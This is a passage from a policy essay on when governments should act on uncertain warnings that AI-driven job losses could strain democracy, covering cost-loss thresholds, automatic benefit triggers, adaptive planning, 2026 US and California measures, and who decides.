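Now suppose better tests make the strain certain. The range becomes 1 to 20 per cent, so years of work on the earlier links have left the main uncertainty where it was. (All these figures are illustrative, and they leave out breakdowns with other causes.)

Near misses provide a little evidence about the final step, since they show how safeguards work under pressure. The rest of the evidence comes from comparisons like the one between Germany and the United States in the 1930s. Such cases are few, and they differ in many other ways.

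### A record for one indicator

Most of these tests depend on somebody writing down the warning before the results come in. A record for junior hiring might look like this, with illustrative thresholds:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If junior hiring in AI-exposed jobs stays at least 15 per cent below its 2022 level throughout 2027, young people in the most exposed regions will become less satisfied with democracy than those in the least exposed |
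| Mechanism | Graduates can't find the office jobs they trained for, and they blame the government |
| Horizon | The end of 2030 |
| Expected intermediate outcomes | By the end of 2028, youth employment falls by at least 3 points more in the most exposed regions. By the end of 2030, the gap in satisfaction widens by at least 0.3 points on a scale of 0 to 10 |
| Refuting result | Hiring stays low, but the gap in satisfaction widens by less than 0.1 points, or widens just as much among people over 65 |
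| Action taken | The date, cost and location of each measure, and the number of people it reached |

The claim is limited to satisfaction with democracy and gives no probability of breakdown, because these results could not test one. If the gap widens by 0.2 points, the result is inconclusive. If hiring recovers in 2027, the claim will not have been tested, and neither its author nor her critics can count that outcome in their favour. If the government helps young people in some regions, analysts should report those regions separately, so that a successful programme isn't mistaken for a false warning.

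Writing the record also shows whether the data are precise enough to detect the effect it predicts. The European Social Survey interviews roughly 2,000 people in a typical country. Perhaps 300 of them are under 30, and about 60 of those live in the most exposed fifth of regions. If answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the change in the gap between two groups of that size would have a standard error of about 0.65, more than twice the predicted effect. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 2,500 young people in each group, in each round of the survey. A government would have to pay for those interviews soon, because a survey in 2030 can't measure how satisfied young people were in 2026.

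## When should a government act on an uncertain warning, and who should decide?

Testing a warning takes years, and even good tests leave it uncertain whether strain will lead to breakdown. A government therefore has to decide how to respond when it knows only the probability of a breakdown. People who use weather forecasts face the same problem on a smaller scale, and a simple rule helps them decide when a precaution is worth its cost. A government can use the rule too, but the rule depends on values that people dispute, so it matters who chooses them.

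### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a measure costs *C*, a breakdown would cause a loss of *L*, and the measure would avert a share *e* of the expected loss. If the chance of breakdown is *p*, the measure saves *p × e × L* on average. The government should act when that saving is greater than the cost:

*p > C / (e L)*

In an illustrative case, a programme for displaced workers costs 1, a breakdown would cost 20, and the programme would halve the expected loss. The threshold is:

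*1 / (0.5 × 20) = 10 per cent*

If a smaller programme cost 0.5 and did the same good, the threshold would be 5 per cent. In the earlier warning-system example, only about 7.5 per cent of warnings came true because breakdown was rare. Such a warning would justify the cheaper programme but not the more expensive one.

The cheaper programme would pay for itself even though most of the spending would be unnecessary. That warning system gave 212 warnings in 1,000 country-years, so acting on all of them would cost 106. Sixteen of the warnings were correct, and the programme would save an average of 10 in each case, or 160 in total. Governments would save a net 54, even after responding to 196 false alarms. The more expensive programme would cost 212 to save the same 160.

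Some programmes bring benefits even without a threat of breakdown. If the more expensive programme brought benefits of 0.4 whatever happened, its net cost would fall to 0.6 and its threshold to 6 per cent, so the same warning would justify it. A government that can learn more by waiting should also count the value of keeping its options open.

### How large is the loss?

The rule looks objective, but the choice of *L* can decide the result. One minister might count only lost economic output, while another adds deaths and decades without free elections. With the dearer programme in the example, the threshold changes like this:

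| Loss from breakdown | Act if the chance of breakdown is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20 per cent |
| 20 | 10 per cent |
| 100 | 2 per cent |
| 500 | 0.4 per cent |

In the last row, the government should act even when the system gives no warning, because the chance of breakdown is still about 0.5 per cent, so no forecast from this system could change the decision. Supporters and opponents of a programme can always get the answer they want by choosing how large a loss to assume.

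Ministers can avoid part of this argument by working out how large the loss would have to be:

*C / (p e) = 1 / (0.075 × 0.5) ≈ 27*

They then need to agree only on whether a breakdown would cost more than 27 times as much as the programme. Two people who estimate the loss at 50 and 500 times the programme's cost could agree that it would.

The value of *e* may be just as doubtful. If the programme averted a tenth of the expected loss instead of half, the threshold would rise from 10 to 50 per cent. Gingrich's study of voters gives some reason for caution, since more generous compensation did little to stop workers affected by technological change from voting for populists. A government may still be right to help those workers, but it can't assume that doing so will protect the courts.

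Forecasters may be tempted to adjust their probabilities to allow for *L*. The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, has admitted exaggerating small chances of rain, so that it might report a 5 per cent chance as 20 per cent, because people who get wet without warning complain more than people who carry an umbrella for nothing. A forecaster who exaggerated the chance of political breakdown in this way would be making the minister's decision without telling anyone. Forecasters should instead publish their honest probability and leave elected politicians to defend their view of the loss.

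Nobody has a well-founded estimate of how likely AI-driven economic change is to cause political or institutional breakdown in rich democracies. Governments can rely less on such an estimate by choosing measures that are useful whatever happens, agreeing in advance on thresholds that trigger action automatically, or planning a sequence of measures that they can change as evidence arrives.

### Measures worthwhile in any future

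Some proposals on AI and work share Wildavsky's preference for general resources over specific plans. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends preparing unemployment insurance for whoever needs it, because help aimed at early-career workers would be a mistake if mid-career workers were the ones in trouble. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs for any reason.

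The economics writer Noah Smith applies the idea more broadly in *Democratic economic policy in the age of AI* (2026). He argues that nobody knows which jobs people will do in ten years or how income will be distributed, so parties should choose policies that are likely to work whatever happens. One of his three principles is that the government should own a stake in companies. The stake would bring in a lot of money if AI made companies very profitable while wages fell, and less if it did not. That makes it a better hedge than a tax on wages, though the government would still lose money if it bought shares at the top of a boom.

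General measures such as unemployment insurance have limits. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that the American system wasn't designed to carry the economy through major structural change, and that sweeping displacement would require other policies. Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's wage while they look for a similar job, so it does little for a claims clerk whose occupation is disappearing, and often nothing for a graduate who hasn't found a first job. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favours targeted, adaptive policy because AI's effects will be uneven.

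The choice between general insurance and targeted help depends mostly on whether officials can identify the affected workers in time. The monitors suggest that young people are having trouble entering certain office jobs, but researchers still dispute how much of this is due to AI. General insurance is safer for now, and targeted help would become easier to defend if the evidence consistently showed that one group was affected.

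### Action thresholds

An action threshold is a pre-agreed level of an indicator at which a specified measure begins. It works like the standby law in the earlier timeline, except that nobody has to decide when to use it.

The United States already has a trigger for extending unemployment benefits. Under a 1970 law, workers in a state can receive up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when the share of insured workers claiming them reaches 5 per cent and is at least 20 per cent higher than in the same period of the previous two years. The 20 per cent condition works badly when workers are displaced for a long time. If the share rose to 5.5 per cent and stayed there for three years, it would no longer be higher than in the previous two years, and a state that used only this trigger would stop the extra payments. States can adopt other triggers that avoid some of this problem.

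The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster trigger in 2019. Under the *Sahm rule*, the government would send payments to households when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous twelve months. Unemployment had risen this much near the start of every American recession since 1970. It did so again in the summer of 2024, but the economy kept growing. Payments triggered by such a false alarm would be expensive, but they would at least reach people while unemployment was rising.

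Neither trigger would catch a slow hiring freeze. In the payroll data, the fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs amounted to about 0.6 per cent of all jobs. Even if every lost job had left one person unemployed, the unemployment rate would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points a year. A threshold for AI would have to use a more direct measure of the strain, such as junior hiring, which firms would have a reason to manipulate.

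Humanitarian agencies also use forecasts as triggers. In July 2020, United Nations agencies sent about $53 each to thousands of households in Bangladesh when forecasts showed severe flooding was likely. The agencies used one forecast to begin preparations and a later, more reliable one to release the money. Pople and colleagues (2021) found that recipient households were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood.

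Flood warnings are easier to test than warnings of political breakdown because floods happen more often. But the two-step approach would still suit economic policy well. A government could cheaply prepare a payment system at the first threshold, then make payments only if the strain continued.

### Adaptive pathways

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a more flexible approach in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), which they applied to water management in the Dutch Rhine delta. Planners first identify each measure's tipping point, the point at which it will stop meeting its goal. For example, a lake might store enough fresh water for dry summers only until demand reaches a certain level. Planners then map which measures they could switch to at that point and which routes an earlier choice would close. They also choose signs to monitor so that they know when to prepare the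 next measure.

For AI, suppose a government expects its tax system to cope until the labour share has fallen by 5 percentage points. The labour share is falling by 1 point a year, and a new tax on capital would take three years to introduce. In this illustrative case, the government has to start work when the fall reaches:

*5 − (3 × 1) = 2 points*

If the labour share were falling by 2 points a year, the government should have started acting before the fall began. An adaptive plan therefore helps little against very rapid change unless the government has prepared the slowest measures in advance.

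Plans like this also rely on future governments to carry out the later steps. Dutch water planners have a strong institution and broad public support behind them, but a minister who inherited a plan for higher taxes on capital might drop it.

The closest American proposal is *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. It recommends collecting data on AI use frequently, planning for a rapid response, and working on an assistance programme that could grow or shrink with AI's effect on jobs. *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, an opinion article in Mint, also recommends scenario planning and steps that suit several kinds of disruption, starting with community colleges.

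### What governments have adopted in 2026

American politicians and researchers produced many proposals in 2026, but few became law. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes several bills in Congress, including one from Senator Ron Wyden with an automatic threshold. The table shows how far each main measure has progressed.

| Measure | Main content | Status |
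|---|---|---|
| California Senate Bill 951 | Employers must disclose when AI causes a mass layoff | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| California Executive Order N-6-26 | State agencies must study warning signs and possible support for workers | Signed on 21 May 2026, but creates no new benefit |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Wyden) | Up to 52 weeks of unemployment benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent | Bill in Congress |
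| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | A tax on AI use that rises with unemployment and pays for new jobs | Bill in Congress |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Taxes on AI use, digital advertising and excess profits, partly for retraining | Bill in Congress |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Large companies and federal agencies must report layoffs related to AI | Bill in Congress |

American unemployment has reached Wyden's threshold of 8.5 per cent in only four periods since the Second World War: the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, the years after the 2008 crash, and 2020. His bill would help in a severe slump, but AI could do a lot of damage to particular occupations before national unemployment came close to that level. Third Way, a centrist think tank, proposes automatic support that expands when layoffs spike, which should respond sooner.

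The rate of the tax on AI use would rise with unemployment, so the tax would bring in more money when workers needed more help. But unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an oil shock, and AI companies would still pay more.

California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026) mostly directs agencies to gather information. Weintraub's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order Requiring New Oversight on AI's Impact* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a research review and a dashboard due within 90 days, and recommendations on layoff notices due within 180 days. The dashboard is the unemployment claims tracker that the state launched in June. Agencies must also examine severance pay, employee ownership and other support, but don't have to provide any of it.

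Senate Bill 951 goes further. *California Amends Its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), from another law firm, Littler, explains that employers will have to state how many layoffs are due to AI or other automation, which tasks the technology will take over and what kind of system is involved. The state will publish quarterly summaries and report on AI's effects on hiring. The law does not change the 60-day notice period or the size of layoff that requires a notice. An insurance company that loses 271 clerks over three years by not replacing those who leave would therefore never have to file a notice.

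In November 2026, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a proposal from the think tank Equitable Growth, argued that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. That is right for measures that are cheap or would be useful however many jobs are lost. When an expensive programme only makes sense if AI displaces millions of people, the uncertainty is a reason to set a threshold for action before starting it.

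### Why warnings often bring no response

Accurate warnings of disaster can fail to prompt action. From late 2010, analysts repeatedly warned of a severe food crisis in Somalia. Most of the extra aid arrived only after the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011, and about 258,000 people died between October 2010 and April 2012. War and restrictions on aid contributed, but donors had also waited for proof.

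Politicians have an incentive to wait, because voters can see the money spent on a false alarm more easily than a crisis that was prevented. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation. It estimated that a dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

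AI makes this problem worse in some ways. The Straits Times' *AI job loss scare looms over American politics* (2026) notes that AI job losses are spread out, whereas factory closures devastated particular towns. Technology companies are also major political donors, and unions represent only a small part of the white-collar workforce. In a February 2026 survey the article cites, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Even so, the layoff-reporting bill, which has sponsors from both parties, has stalled along with similar bills, according to World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, a Chinese-language article relaying a New York Times report. Most Republicans have followed President Trump's hands-off approach to AI.

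California acted sooner, but partly because of visible layoffs and union pressure. CalMatters' *After AI layoffs, Newsom orders state government to find ways* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed his order the day after Meta laid off 8,000 people. In February, union leaders had threatened to withhold support from his expected presidential campaign unless he protected workers from AI. Without an organised group pressing for action, an indicator might have achieved much less.

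Passing a law in time doesn't guarantee that help reaches people. American lawmakers created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 because they expected freer trade to put some people out of work, but the government approved no workers' petitions until 1969. Leibenluft (2026) concludes in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that the programme failed to reach many of the people it was meant to help. Workers had to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade, and a programme limited to people displaced by AI would have the same difficulty with proving cause. California's tracker couldn't settle such claims, as Engadget's *California launches tracker for AI-related job losses* notes.

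### The "if and then" objection

Some critics think people should spend less time on imagined futures. The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the best-known version of this objection in *If and Then* (2007), an article about nanotechnology. He argued that speculative ethics starts with an "if", such as the possibility that engineers might one day connect brains directly to computers, and moves on to a "then", the moral problem this would cause. In his view, people eventually forget the "if" and treat the problem as something they already have to solve, which leaves less attention for real problems.

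The same thing can happen with AI. One author might write that if AI did most office work, income tax revenue would collapse. A second might then ask how governments should replace income tax, and a third might criticise governments for having no plan. None of them would have shown that AI will do most office work. If there were a 20 per cent chance of that and a 50 per cent chance that revenue would then collapse, the chance of a collapse by this route would be 10 per cent. The cost-loss rule requires such a figure, which makes it harder to forget that the original claim was conditional. Nordmann's supporters could fairly reply that an invented probability only makes speculation look scientific.

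A related criticism is that anticipation adds to hype about AI, because anyone who warns that AI could transform the economy has to accept some of AI companies' claims about their products and may help to sell those products.

The philosopher Seth Lazar replied to both objections in 2025. He agrees that people predict complex social change badly and often assume that a technology will have the same effects everywhere. He proposes that they work within a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from current AI systems and institutions, and look for particular hazards that make a bad outcome more likely, without predicting how everything will turn out. On hype, he argues that a conditional claim about what a capability would do is not an advertisement for it, and that calling something hype doesn't refute evidence of progress. He thinks it is an empirical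 question whether concern about the future takes attention from present harms.

Lazar considers anticipation especially valuable when technology is advancing quickly, discoveries can reach users soon, outcomes vary widely and people have some means of influencing them. He cites a success in which researchers warned early that algorithms used to make decisions about people could discriminate, and he credits these warnings with reducing the harm. But this example has the same problem as the millennium bug, because he can't show how much harm would have occurred without the warnings.

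Lazar's approach answers Nordmann fairly well for the nearer dangers. A continued fall in junior hiring is within the horizon, since it requires no new invention and researchers can already measure it. A state that no longer needs its workers is much further away. Lazar suspects that even transformative AI is within the horizon, because he expects it to resemble today's systems and arrive in a broadly familiar world. Someone who expects AI to change the economy beyond recognition should be more doubtful, because forecasters would have less evidence to work from.

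His reply on hype works better for careful essays than for the headlines about them, which often leave out the condition.

### Whose assumptions and whose data

Every forecast includes choices that favour some people's concerns. A model that measures damage by lost GDP gives no weight to a parent who leaves paid work to care for a child. Chatham House, a London research institute, recommends that policy-makers label their assumptions openly, ask whose interests they serve, and consider what would happen if they proved wrong. It accepts that anticipatory governance can't work without assumptions, and says governments should prepare equally for failure and success. For an AI warning, that means publishing what the programme would cost if the feared job losses never came, and what inaction would cost if they did.

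AI companies now help supply both the data and the proposals. AP's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) reports that the nonprofit RAISE US has more than $500 million to help workers adapt. Its main partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation. Its head, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, warns of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy". Its advisers include Brynjolfsson and Autor, who worked on the payroll and Chinese import studies, and the president of the largest American union federation. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) lists both Raimondo and an OpenAI policy head as participants in a task force on AI and work.

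These connections don't show that anyone's findings are wrong. The companies understand their products well, and it's reasonable to ask them to pay for some of the disruption they cause. But their money is small compared with the problem they describe. If RAISE US spread $500 million across the 25 million jobs that Boston Consulting Group thinks AI could eliminate in the United States within five years, it would have $20 per job.

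A company's interests could bias its forecasts in either direction, because predicting great disruption may impress investors, while predicting little may discourage regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. Yet Anthropic acknowledged in its June 2026 policy framework that it can't confidently forecast AI capabilities even a few years ahead. Governments should therefore use company data but let independent researchers check it against payroll and tax records. Companies also shouldn't choose the thresholds at which they would have to pay.

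Employers have similar conflicts of interest under California's new law, because they decide whether AI caused a layoff "in substantial part", a phrase the law doesn't define. A firm might blame AI to look modern, or avoid mentioning it to escape criticism.

It would be sensible for an independent statistical office to publish the forecast and its assumptions, and for parliament then to decide how much to spend and which losses matter most. Voters would be able to see whether the office had been wrong or parliament had ignored it.

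### Predicting unrest and suppressing it

The cost-loss rule works just as well for a ruler who wants to stay in power. If *L* is the loss of office and *C* is the cost of arresting some organisers, even a small chance of revolt can seem worth acting on. A government can respond to the same warning of unrest by creating jobs or by sending in police.

Governments seem to repress people in anticipation of unrest. *Contagious Rebellion and Preemptive Repression* (Danneman and Ritter, 2014) found that states used more repression when nearby countries had civil conflict. Nearby conflict is also one of the four variables in the Political Instability Task Force's model, so rulers and forecasters may be responding to the same sign. In Xinjiang, Chinese police have gone further and used a data platform to flag individuals. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) found that the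 platform's criteria included lawful behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the neighbours.

Democracies have also misjudged who should decide how to use warnings. In 1964 the US Army began Project Camelot, a social science programme to predict and influence internal wars in developing countries. Chilean academics and politicians learned of it and feared American interference, and the Defense Department cancelled it in 1965. The researchers may have hoped to prevent violence, but people in the countries they planned to study had no say in how the army would use the results.

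Forecasters can reduce the danger by measuring conditions such as hiring and public services instead of tracking individuals, and by publishing results only for regions large enough to hide who said what. They should also keep peaceful protest out of any measure of breakdown, or a government could call its critics a threat to stability. Giving the forecasts to ministries that can provide jobs or benefits would help, though the police could still read a public report. Chatham House suggests assessing the risks of a proposed AI system before anyone develops it, including whether its data could be abused and whether a simpler method would do. It may be right not to build a system that predicts which people will protest.

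### What citizen engagement has contributed

Citizens can help a government decide which losses matter and who should pay to prevent them, though they can't estimate the probability of breakdown any better than experts can. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 people chosen to resemble the population, tried this with climate change in 2017. After hearing from experts, 80 per cent of the members said they would pay higher taxes on high-emission activities. A parliamentary committee took up the assembly's recommendations, and the government later raised the carbon tax. The government might have done so anyway, but the assembly had given ministers evidence that people could accept higher taxes now to reduce a future danger.

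This went less well in France. In 2019 and 2020, 150 randomly chosen citizens prepared 149 proposals for cutting emissions. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected some and the government weakened others. In 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. An exercise meant to make policy more legitimate can make it less so if politicians promise more influence than they will allow.

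Random Lengths News' *Gov. Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare Workers and Businesses* (2026) describes a statewide deliberation on AI in California that is open to every resident, with results meant to inform the work under the governor's order. Open invitations tend to attract people with strong views or free time, so the participants may not represent the workers most at risk. The state could add a randomly chosen panel and pay its members for their time. It could ask them, for example, how large a fall in junior hiring should start a programme, and whether they would still support the programme if half the money went to people who would have found work anyway.
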